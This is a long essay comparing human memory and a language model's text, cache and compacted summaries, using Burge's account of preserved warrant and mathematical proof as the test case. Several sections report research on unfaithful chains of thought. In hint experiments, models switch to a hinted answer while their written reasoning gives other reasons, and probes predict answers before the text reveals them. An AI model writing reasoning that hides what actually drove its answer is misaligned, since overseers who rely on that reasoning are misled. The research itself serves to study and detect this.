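*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) isolates the role of the cache using 59 prompts on which a small model had written different tokens in two 16-bit formats. The model repeated the step where the outputs diverged, with the same text but with the cache from the other format. In 47.5 percent of cases, it switched to the other format's token. The cache therefore carried traces of how earlier sums had been rounded, which the text lacked. The model was already sensitive to rounding on these prompts, so the figure is weak evidence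 of how often this happens in general.

Such traces are not reasons for anything, and Beckmann and Butlin think the traces are probably too small to alter a representation like the plan to end a line with "rabbit". Deleting the cache in the middle of a proof could still change how the proof continues.

### Why a person cannot recompute a memory

Apart from rounding, it makes no difference whether a model keeps its cache or rebuilds it from the text. The text records everything the model received, including the outcome of every random choice between tokens, and the weights don't change between runs. Because attention at each token covers only that token and the ones before it, tokens 51 to 5,000 don't affect how the model processes token 50, even if they are already in the text.

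None of this is true of the mathematician who returns to page 3 after a month. She has learned other things since, and she knows what the lemma is for. Nobody recorded the stray thoughts and sketches that went into her first attempt. If she works through the argument again, she may understand it better or misread it.

A person who goes back over an argument may find a mistake in it. Rebuilding a model's cache doesn't check the argument in this way, because any error the model made while processing step 1 will recur when it recomputes the vectors. To check step 1, the model has to write something new about it.

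Burge distinguishes preserving a warrant from acquiring it again. The distinction matters for a person, who may remember a lemma but be unable to prove it a second time. For a model with its text intact, preserving and reacquiring a warrant lead to the same internal state, so its later behavior doesn't depend on which one happened. The resulting states differ only if the text is gone, for instance because the system has replaced it with a summary.

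### Changing the cache behind an unchanged text

The text normally determines the cache, so researchers can separate the effects of the two only by changing the vectors and leaving the text alone. In a drastic version of this, Qasim and colleagues gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?", but at one of its 30 layers they replaced the vectors with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" whichever layer they chose.

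That replaced what the model was processing at the time. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed only what it had processed earlier. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They found a vector for a concept, such as cats, by comparing the model's internal states when the prompt was to talk about cats and when it was to talk about anything.
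2. They gave the model a fixed opening message and a fixed reply. While the model built its cache for this text, they added the concept's vector in layers 21 to 42.
3. They stopped adding the vector but kept the cache.
4. They asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message, supplied the words "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

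They repeated this for nine concepts and compared the results with runs in which they injected nothing. The outcome depended heavily on what else was in the opening message. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary by the same team, give these averages:

| Added to the opening message | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" after injection |
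|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Meaningless filler | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| An explanation of how a model could detect an injection | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| A poetic text about attention | 46.9% | 30.2% |

Within each row, the model had the same text in both runs, and the vector injection had ended before the question came, so the difference must come from the cache. This holds even in the last row, where the injection made "yes" less likely.

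Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used other questions to check whether the injection had just disturbed the model in a way that favoured "yes". Answers to plain factual questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen, moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be a general disturbance when the model is unsure. But random noise of the same strength as the concept vectors had almost no effect.

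The cache also carried information about which concept it was. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and looked for its choice in the layers just below the output. With the best prompt, they could identify "programming" 99.9 percent of the time and "death" 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread".

Critics doubt that this is introspection. Shashwat Singh and colleagues found that models which detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from comparable changes to the input text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that identifying the concept inside the model shows only that the injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this last point. Persistence is enough for the question about memory, because a concept put into the cache can affect a later answer only if later passes use more than the text.

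The results are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the injected vector was strong and came from outside the model. If the researchers had deleted the cache after step 3 and let the model rebuild it from the text, the concept would have disappeared, and the probability of "yes" would have fallen from 39.9 percent back to 0.8 percent. vgel and colleagues call the cache a "persistent hidden state within a conversation", but add that in normal use a model could not distinguish a recomputed cache from a stored one.

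It is also unclear how much of what a prover needs is in the cache. The experiment shows that a topic can persist there until the next message, but it did not test whether the cache records how sure the model was of a lemma, or whether the model had proved the lemma or only assumed it. A chain of thought may also be many times longer than the exchange in the experiment.

### What is lost when the model picks a token

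Suppose that after "2 × 3 =" the model gives 6 a probability of 0.55 and 5 a probability of 0.30. If the system picks 6, the text will not show that 5 was a serious candidate. Kshirsagar (2026) says in *The Weight of Silence* that picking a word discards everything else the final vector represented.

That is true of the word the next pass starts from, but the cache still holds the keys and values from the equals sign, where the model was computing scores for the candidates. If 5 was already a candidate by layer 60, later tokens can use that information in the layers above. Only the last layer's output is used solely to choose the token.

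The cache does not remove the limit set by a model's number of layers. A layer can use only what the layers below it produced at earlier tokens, so information in the cache can move to later tokens and higher layers, but never to lower layers. If an 80-layer model first works out a lemma in layer 70 at token 50, later tokens can use that result only in their top ten layers until the model writes the lemma as text, which enters at the bottom layer. A calculation that needs more than 80 layers in sequence therefore has to pass through the text, even though the cache is tens of thousands of times larger than the text.

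### Models that pass on vectors instead of words

Some experimental models get around this by sending a vector back to the bottom layer instead of a word. *Tyler* (2026) sets out the difference in symbols. Let x(t) be the sequence of vectors the model has received so far, a(t) the token it picks and emb(a(t)) that token's entry in the fixed table. An ordinary model continues with

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by emb(a(t))

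while a model that reasons in hidden vectors continues with

x(t+1) = x(t) followed by z(t)

where z(t) is one or more vectors that need not correspond to any word. In the best-known method, Coconut, z(t) is the model's own final vector from the previous step. It does not have to settle on one candidate, and according to the survey *The Latent Space* (2026), such vectors can represent several lines of reasoning at once.

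The advantage depends on the task. Farhan and Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, compared the two approaches on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They also tried a version of Coconut with an extra memory that lasts through all the hidden steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Written steps | Hidden vectors | Hidden vectors with extra memory |
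|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 40.6 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 11.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Planning through a network of facts (ProsQA) | 55.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |

Hidden vectors did best when the model had to search for a route, which is where keeping several possibilities open should help most. In arithmetic, settling on an exact number seems more useful.

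Farhan and Chaudhary think that plain Coconut loses information over its hidden steps. By the sixth step, its vector has a similarity of only 0.126 to the first, which they interpret as a loss of 87 percent of the information. The low similarity doesn't establish that loss, because two vectors can point in different directions and still contain the same fact. Models of this kind can also still access their earlier vectors through the cache, as *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) notes. The gains from the extra memory are better evidence of this loss, though they come from one training run of a very small model.

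A model may also carry a vector forward without using the information in it. Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-weight model to choose chess moves after a series of hidden steps, then replaced the hidden vectors with random noise of the same size. The model played legal moves as often as before. Replacing all the vectors with one fixed vector made no difference either, and removing them did only slight harm. The training had apparently improved the model's weights without teaching it to use the vectors as memory. To learn whether a model uses the information they find in its vectors, researchers therefore have to change that information and see whether the output changes.

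### Is the text the only carrier?

Levy and colleagues are right that a model needs only the text to continue from where it was, apart from rounding differences. But its later passes also use vectors that already contain the results of processing the earlier text. When researchers change those vectors and keep the words the same, the model's answers change. Birch is therefore wrong that only the transcript connects the steps of an unbroken chain of thought.

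In a proof, what a later step uses matters more than what could be reconstructed. A mathematician who remembers her lemma is relying on her memory, even if a complete set of notes would have let her prove it again. By the same standard, a model that uses vectors from step 1 at step 6 is relying on something it has carried forward. But the model's text and weights determine nearly everything it carries. The mathematician may remember a reason that she never wrote down and could not find again. If the model's cache holds a reason that isn't in the text, the model would compute the same reason again by reprocessing that text.

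## Reconstructive human memory and exact retention in models

On Burge's account, a step keeps its warrant only if memory preserves its content and force. Human memory often alters both, which is why Christensen and Kornblith used the psychology of memory to argue against him. A model's context holds every earlier token exactly as the model wrote it until the system replaces the text with a summary. A model might therefore seem to preserve its steps better than any person could.

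### How people rebuild what they remember

For *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it at longer and longer intervals. In the original, which LibreTexts' *Autobiographical Memories* reprints, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a war party in canoes. One joins the party and decides during the fighting that his companions are ghosts. In one reader's version after 20 hours, given in DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts*, the canoe has become a boat and the ghosts are the enemy. The first change is harmless, like renaming a variable in a proof, but the second alters the story, more like swapping a theorem's assumption with its conclusion.

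Several attempts to replicate Bartlett's results failed. Then Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, tested people on the same story after 15 minutes, a week and six months. People forgot more as time passed, distorted a growing share of what they still recalled, and at long delays added statements that were not in the story.

Bartlett reported some very accurate recall, and he did not conclude that memory is always unreliable. He expected people to do better with material that fits what they already know. "The War of the Ghosts" did not fit what his British readers knew, so a mathematician who recalls a lemma from her own field is in a better position than they were.

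In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott produced false memories within minutes. They gave students lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", but left out the word that connected them, here "sleep". When students wrote down what they remembered straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40 percent of the time with 12-word lists and 55 percent of the time with a larger set of 15-word lists. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) note that on an immediate test people report the missing word about as often as words from the middle of the list.

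Similarly, a mathematician who has proved that the sum of two odd squares is never a square, a cube or a multiple of 4 might also "remember" proving that it is never a multiple of 5, which is false because 1 + 9 = 10.

The percentages do not show how often this would happen. Koriat and colleagues warn against treating the lists as typical of real-life remembering, because researchers have mainly used them to study how false memories arise. The effect also varies widely between lists. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists designed to produce it. Some misled at least 60 percent of people, and others misled far fewer.

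### Wording and meaning

People usually forget the exact wording of a sentence long before its meaning. *Context Breeds False Memories for Indeterminate Sentences* describes experiments by Sachs in which people encountered a sentence inside a longer passage. After 80 syllables, or up to 27 seconds, they often mistook a rewording for the original, but they did not make this mistake when the new sentence had a different meaning.

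Later work measures the two kinds of memory separately. In *Video, text, and memory*, people recognised fewer of the exact sentences a day after reading a text, and fewer still after a week. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* reports that people remembered exact items better when they saw them more than once or studied them for longer, and worse when their attention was divided. This supports Descartes's advice to run through a proof repeatedly, at least as a way of remembering it.

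Some wording may stay in memory longer than people realise. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, people read a 32-page chapter of 3,772 words to judge how well it taught its subject, without knowing their memory would be tested. They showed lasting memory for its exact words. The paper suggests that earlier tests were not sensitive enough to detect such memory.

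Memory can meet Burge's condition on content without keeping the wording, as long as it keeps the proposition. But in mathematics, two sentences can share nearly all their words and ideas and still differ in truth. "Every number greater than 1 has a prime factor" is true, while "some prime is a factor of every number greater than 1" is false. Someone who remembers only that the lemma was about numbers and their prime factors could reconstruct either one.

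None of these experiments used proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) also distinguishes episodic memory, which is of events, from semantic memory, which is of facts. A person who remembers sitting at a desk and proving a lemma has an episodic memory, but the proof needs the lemma itself. A mathematician may also have used that lemma many times, while Bartlett's readers had no reason to think about the ghost story again until he asked. People probably remember lemmas better than these experiments suggest, but there is no reason to think that their memory works like a recording.

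### Why rebuilding need not make memory unreliable

Michaelian (2011), in *Generative memory*, argues that reconstructing a memory does not by itself make it untrustworthy. He describes how people take in only part of an experience, keep its meaning but not its form, and combine this with what they already know into a memory trace. To recall the experience, they use the trace and their general knowledge to work out what probably happened. The trace can also change while it settles and each time they retrieve it.

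In his view, the same processes produce accurate memories and distorted ones, much as normal vision produces optical illusions. Psychologists study the distortions because they reveal how the processes work, but this focus can make memory look less reliable than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports little evidence that reconstructing memories generally makes them less accurate.

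Michaelian's main example is source monitoring, by which people judge where a memory came from. Memories of things people have seen usually contain more visual detail than memories of things they have imagined. People can therefore use the amount of detail to tell the two apart, usually without noticing. They go wrong when they have imagined something unusually vividly, but the method is reliable overall because most detailed memories come from experience.

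Michaelian holds that people can remember slightly more than they took in. After looking at a photograph, for example, people often remember a little of the scene beyond its edges. He counts this as remembering if it is accurate, comes from a reliable memory system and "does not go too far beyond" the trace. He also observes that Burge's argument relies on a purely preservative form of memory.

Michaelian gives people a good reason to trust their memories in general, but a memory that is only close to the original is not enough in a proof. Suppose the mathematician who proved that two odd squares never add up to a square recalls that they never add up to a cube either. This happens to be true, and on Michaelian's view she might even be justified in believing it if memory is reliable. But her argument on page 3 was only about squares, so a proof that relied on her memory of the claim about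 cubes would have a gap.

Memory reconstructs the force of a thought as well as its content. Michaelian cites experiments in which imagining an event made people more likely to remember it later as real. In others, people who learned how something turned out remembered having thought it more probable than they really had. Similarly, a mathematician who once gave a conjecture even odds might read that it is true and remember having been sure all along. If she then cites it as something she had established, she has remembered its content correctly but misremembered its force.

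### Why keeping a token is different from using it

A model's context does not change in these ways. If the model wrote "odd" at token 50, "odd" is still there at token 5,000, and so is the "suppose" that began a case. The text is a better record than human memory of what was claimed, and of whether it was supposed or asserted if the model put that into words.

Some systems discard part of the cache to save space, so later passes may be unable to access a word that is still in the transcript. *KV Cache as a Reasoning Primitive for Long Context Reasoning* argues that what they discard affects which premises a model can still use, and therefore whether it answers related questions consistently.

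Even a system that keeps everything may not use it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, illustrate this with three linked projects. An agent has to predict whether project Quince is complete, whether project Rue has a valid audit receipt and whether Verbena, which depends on both, can go ahead. Quince and Rue are each equally likely to be ready or not, independently of each other. A mistake about Quince or Rue costs 1/4, and a mistake about Verbena costs 1/2. An agent that knows nothing about the projects does best to answer "no" to everything, which has an average cost of:

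1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8

The last term contains 1/4 because both projects are ready only a quarter of the time. Now suppose the agent's memory records whether Quince is complete:

| What the memory contains | Lowest possible cost | Cost for an agent that answers "no" unless it has both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Quince only | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Quince and Rue | 0 | 0 |

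When Quince is the only fact in memory, the cautious agent does no better than with an empty memory. The fact is stored perfectly but doesn't change what the agent does. Similarly, a model might have "suppose x is even" in its context and still reason as though x were even in every case.

In early long-context tests, from 2023, a model had to find a sentence hidden in a long text. It could often do this by matching words in the question with words in the text. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues removed this shortcut. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model would have to say which character has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of such questions correctly with short texts, but 69.7 percent with texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

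In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues gave five models problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, with irrelevant material added. Performance fell by between 13.9 and 85 percent as the input grew longer, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It still fell when the added material was only blank space. So a model may be able to repeat a lemma exactly but reason from it less well than it would in a shorter context.

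Developers have since released much better models, so these percentages are a poor guide to models in late 2026. But they show that retaining information perfectly and using it well are separate abilities that need separate tests. *Operative Contexts* makes the same distinction for agents with long-term memory, between what they store and the information that guides their actions.

The software around a model can also leave out text the model needs. *Epistemic Memory Failures in Long-Form Narrative Agents* describes an agent that wrote 90 chapters of fiction, more than 180,000 tokens, over three months. Its characters kept asking about things they had learned in earlier chapters. The facts in the story were consistent, but the software favoured recent text when choosing what to show the model and regularly omitted important facts from the middle of chapters. A prover with the same problem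 might prove a lemma twice, which wastes time but does not make the proof wrong.

### When a summary replaces the text

Compaction replaces the text with a summary, so it ends exact retention. The original may still exist in a log, but later passes have neither its tokens nor the vectors computed from them. What they can use depends on the summary's content and wording.

Suppose a model wants to know which remainders a square can leave when divided by 4. It writes:

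1. Let x be any whole number.
2. Suppose x is even. Then x = 2k for some whole number k, so x² = 4k², which leaves remainder 0.
3. The odd case still needs checking.

The system then compacts this to "x is even, so x² leaves remainder 0 when divided by 4". The algebra is right, and most of the content is there. But the model only supposed that x was even, and the summary presents this as fact, which leaves no odd case to check. The model may conclude that every square is a multiple of 4, which is false for 9. It could then fail to prove the lemma about two odd squares, which needs the remainder from the odd case.

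A better summary, about as short as the bad one, would be "Case 1, assuming x is even: remainder 0. Case 2, x odd: not done." To produce it, the summariser has to treat "suppose" as part of the mathematics and keep the assumption it introduces.

Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied whether summaries keep the source and certainty of a claim. In one claim, a patient's adult son reported that the patient is allergic to penicillin, but the records did not confirm it. Kwon wrote each of 60 claims in two ways, with the same source and certainty. One version put these in labelled fields, such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY", and the other put them in brackets after the claim.

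A model then compressed each claim together with seven unrelated notes, to a total of at most 25 words or at most 12. A separate reader model saw only the result and judged whether it presented the claim as established, as qualified or not at all. There were three runs for each claim at each length. The labelled version kept its qualification more often on both models that Kwon tested:

| Model | Labelled fields | Brackets |
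|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |

The model often dropped the claim altogether, which is a separate failure from storing a rumour as fact. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28 percent of the bracketed claims as plain fact, compared with 11 percent of the labelled ones. Making the bracketed note longer did not help. Kwon published a prediction, repeated the experiment on Haiku with 60 new claims, and got nearly the same difference (28.6 against 13.1 percent).

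Most compactions of a proof would allow far more than 25 words, and Kwon found little difference when the model had more room. Claude models judged the results, although a check that used no model gave the same result about which version did better. Kwon also tested rumours and uncertain reports, not suppositions. A supposition could be harder to lose, because the proof visibly depends on it. But dropping "suppose" does more damage than dropping "probably", which makes one claim look too certain, because it affects every line that depends on the supposition.

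Ordinary conversation may be especially easy to distort. In *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon examined entries that models had written into memory. Of those based on hearsay in conversation, 55 percent had lost the signs of how far to trust the claim, compared with 7 percent of those based on business email. A chain of thought, with its guesses and second thoughts, probably resembles conversation more than email in this respect.

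### What a model does with a bad summary

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that models mostly trusted overconfident summaries. They responded to how confident the wording was, and usually not to where the claim came from. Five models had to decide whether an employee called Alice could have access to various things. Her real status was "viewer", but she was listed in their memory as an administrator. When the entry was worded as plain fact, all five wrongly granted access, at a rate of 81 percent. When the wording was changed to "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0 and 40 percent. Adding that the claim came from a user made no difference for three of the models and almost none for a fourth.

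Kwon made these cases by hand, so the rates are not estimates of how often models make such mistakes in practice. But they suggest that the model in the example about squares would accept "x is even".

A summary that omits a key rule can be worse than no summary. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested conversations of about 25 turns in which an easily overlooked rule, such as a unit or an exemption, determined the right dollar amount. One model summarised the conversation, and another tried to calculate the amount from the summary. As the summaries got shorter, the second model's success rate fell from 46 percent to zero. The summaries tended to keep names, chatter and an outdated answer but drop the rule. The second model repeated this wrong answer in up to 39 percent of trials, whereas with an empty memory it always declined to answer. When the first model was instructed to keep the source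 information, the success rate stayed between 56 and 82 percent.

The same would be true of a proof. A model with the bad summary has no reason to start again, but one that has completely lost its work on squares will have to, and it may then consider both cases.

One remedy is to check each summary against the original before deleting anything. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proposes breaking a stored memory into its claims, relations and qualifications, and accepting it only if the history supports them all. "x is even" would fail this test, because the history contains it only as a supposition. A less obvious failure is a summary that joins two true statements with an unsupported "so".

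A summary can also be accurate when the model writes it and become misleading later. Suppose lemma 5 depends on lemma 2, and the model finds a mistake in lemma 2 after compaction. If the summary lists both lemmas as proved but omits that dependency, the model may withdraw lemma 2 and keep using lemma 5. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) addresses this problem in agents by recording the reasons for each verdict. This method was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37 percent fewer checks in the main test, but it works only to the extent that the agent records those reasons.

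Very long tasks may need several compactions, each starting from the previous summary. Bartlett studied a similar process by having people pass a story along a chain. *Bartlett revisited* used word lists to compare this method with his other one, in which the same person recalls the material several times. People who recalled a list repeatedly remembered about as many of its words each time, but the number fell sharply when each person passed what they remembered to the next. A model that summarises its own summary uses the same weights throughout, but it has nothing from the original except what the last summary kept. In that respect it is like the next person in the chain, who can only guess at words that an earlier person left out.

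Formal proof limits the harm. A model writing in Lean may waste hours if it forgets the odd case, but the kernel will reject any proof that omits that case.

### A better archive or better preservation?

Burge's conditions on content and force apply differently to the three kinds of record:

| | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Human recall | The meaning usually returns, but one important word may go missing | People judge it partly from what the memory is like, and are usually right |
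| Full context | The exact words remain, but the model may misread or overlook them | "Suppose" remains, but the model may ignore it |
| Compacted context | Only what the summary keeps can return | It depends on whether the summary marks suppositions and doubts |

In Burge's account, preservative memory has to make an earlier step available to the reasoning that uses it, with the right content and force. A model with its full context stores earlier steps more exactly than human memory does, but exact retention alone does not make it a better example of preservative memory. The mathematician's notes on page 3 are just as exact, yet they don't help her on page 90 if she doesn't consult them.

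A model has an advantage here over a person with notes, because it doesn't need to remember that a note exists and turn back to it. If a later pass correctly uses both "odd" and "suppose", the model meets these two conditions at least as well as a person who remembers the lemma, but if it overlooks one of those words, it fails a condition that a person with a much vaguer memory might have met. So we have to compare them step by step, rather than by how much text is stored or how accurately.

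Rebuilding a lemma can also help people, because they use other things they know and sometimes correct a mistake. If the mathematician's notes leave out "odd", she may think of 9 + 16 = 25 and put the word back. When a model leaves out "odd" at token 50, the false lemma is still in the text at token 5,000, and the model has to detect the mistake itself.

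## Whether the written steps contain the model's reasons

Memory can preserve only a warrant that already exists. Burge's first condition is that a step was warranted when the reasoner took it. In a chain of thought, the obvious source of that warrant is the argument the model wrote. Suppose a model writes out the argument about remainders and concludes that two odd squares never add up to a square. It may have reached this lemma through that argument, or it may have absorbed the lemma from its training text and written the argument to go with it. In the second case, the written argument is not what supports the lemma 5,000 tokens later, even if the context retains the argument exactly.

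A chain of thought is faithful if its text reflects what produced the answer. Nobody can judge this just by reading. As *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains, a model can write a perfectly consistent chain whether it worked step by step or explained its answer afterwards. Researchers therefore change the text and see what happens to the answer. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for this. Let q be the question, r the written steps and a the model's answer. The score for step i is:

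log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r with step i changed)

If the change lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the score is 0.

A score of 0 doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step. Suppose an experimenter changes the claim that odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 to the false claim that they leave 3. A model that followed the false claim would add 3 and 3, get 6, and still find a remainder of 2, so its conclusion wouldn't change even though it had used the step.

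*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes whether the text drives the answer from whether it reflects the computation inside the model. Experiments that change the text test only whether it drives the answer, so even a high score doesn't show that the text reflects the computation.

### Stopping the chain early

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the main methods for testing whether the written steps contain the model's reasons to work from 2023. That year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the chains of thought of Claude models, and Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts.

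In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the chain of thought short after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. They also made the model answer before it had written any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the answer was the same at every point.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
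|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 67.9 | 56.1 |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 19.4 | 31.2 | 9.9 |

The paper's title fits the first row much better than the last. In mathematics the answer usually changed over the course of the written steps, so these models had not settled on an answer before they began to write.

An answer that never changes could still depend on the reasoning. In the multiple-choice test, Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option, so an option whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.99 would count as no change. Similarly, a mathematician may suspect from the start that a conjecture is true but still need the proof to justify asserting it.

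In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked probabilities as well as answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a chain. First, they made the model answer early. Second, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal vectors. Third, they had a separate model read the partial text and report which answer, if any, the text had reached.

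On MMLU, a test mostly of factual recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before a reader of the text could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the contrast was smaller, 0.435 against 0.227, so a reader of its text lagged somewhat behind the probe even on hard questions.

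Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" appeared almost only in chains where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, though not reliably at the same moment. The phrases were therefore not just for show, and they are less likely to be a code for something unrelated, a possibility Levy and colleagues raised.

### Putting a mistake into a step

Jia and Mu took a model's correct solutions, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In a word problem, for instance, they might change a 2 to a 7. The model could then follow the mistake to a wrong answer, correct it openly or continue as if it were not there. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended with a wrong answer.

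| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

In Gemma and Llama, mistakes did more damage on harder tasks. The columns are not quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the word problems and inserted false statements in the other tests. But when they altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task, Gemma followed the mistake 64.5 percent of the time. The 40.9 percent figure is probably too high. Two people who checked a random sample by hand put the rate at 24 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 percent on MMLU and zero on the word problems, so the order of the three tests stayed the same.

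The third model, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, rarely followed the mistakes. It may have ignored the altered step, or it may have read the step and rejected it. In the second case it would still be using the written steps, just as a mathematician uses her notes when she finds a false lemma in them and repairs it. Jia and Mu could not reliably distinguish these cases. When they reworded the instructions for the model that sorted the results, the share of recoveries it classed as silent rose from 4 to 89 percent.

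All three models are small by 2026 standards. The results on easy problems also have a simple explanation, since the question is still in the context and the model can work out the answer from it again.

### Replacing the steps with filler

A model might benefit from the extra forward passes that writing gives it rather than from what it writes. The row of dots that Wei and colleagues tried in 2022 did not help. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) took chains of thought from two audio models and replaced growing portions of them with "lorem ipsum" filler text. The more of a chain the filler replaced, the less often the model gave its original answer. Cutting the chain short or adding logical mistakes also changed the answers markedly.

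Filler does help some newer models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra without any written reasoning. The model solved 77 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and about 12 percentage points more when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 500. The numbers are unrelated to the problems, but each one gives the model another set of vectors to compute with. On most other tests, filler made little or no difference. The experiment added filler to the prompt rather than substituting it for written steps, so it doesn't show that filler can replace a proof. But the result shows that when a model does better after writing a long argument, the argument's content may not account for all of the improvement.

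### Hints that the text leaves out

A text can also be unfaithful by omission. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, say C. The hints included claims that the model had chosen C when it answered the same question in an earlier conversation, that a Stanford professor favoured C, and that someone had stolen the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, a second model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

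Models acknowledged the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5 percent, for the one about the model's own earlier answer. That hint supplies the kind of premise that a substantive use of memory needs. In most of these cases, the model adopted an answer because of a claim about its own past but gave other reasons for it, so a reader would take the chain for ordinary reasoning about the subject.

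The percentages depend heavily on the method. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who devised the six types of hint in 2025, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 39 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 percent. Young found a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same chains differently raised Young's overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent.

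The chain of thought is still a better record of the model's reasons than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for words connected with each hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not the final answer in 55.4 percent of cases, and in neither place in 11.8 percent. The search is crude because a word like "source" can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint.

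### Problems that need written steps

On sufficiently hard problems, a model must rely on the chain to compute the answer, because each pass has only a fixed number of layers. Pan and colleagues cite a proof that such a model cannot determine in a single pass whether an arbitrarily long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. If it can write "even" or "odd" after each digit, each pass only has to update the result for one digit. Researchers have found attention heads that carry interim results forward in this way, for example by attending to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

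Empirical results are consistent with the theory. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a forward pass. Pan and colleagues describe a survey of 20 benchmarks, which found that writing out steps helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, the fields that rely on proofs.

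But newer models can do more without writing. GPT-5.5 solved 39 percent of the competition problems without written steps, about half as many as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's testers estimate that it can do about half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. It still solved only 15 percent of KenKen puzzles, in which every entry in a grid limits the others.

So even if a model had to write to produce a sixty-page proof, it might not have needed the written argument for any particular lemma. The argument about odd squares takes a person a minute or two, and a model like Astra may well be able to complete it before writing anything. The model most clearly needs the text for results that combine many earlier ones.

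### What the Catalan numbers show

A model can need a written result even if that result doesn't explain how the model reached its answer. The Catalan program that Levy and colleagues describe needs the numbers 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but these numbers don't show how it got 42, because the multiplication and addition happen outside the list.

The list is compatible with more than one method. Instead of multiplying the list by its reverse, a different program could get 42 from 14 alone, because each Catalan number is a simple multiple of the one before:

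14 × 18/6 = 42

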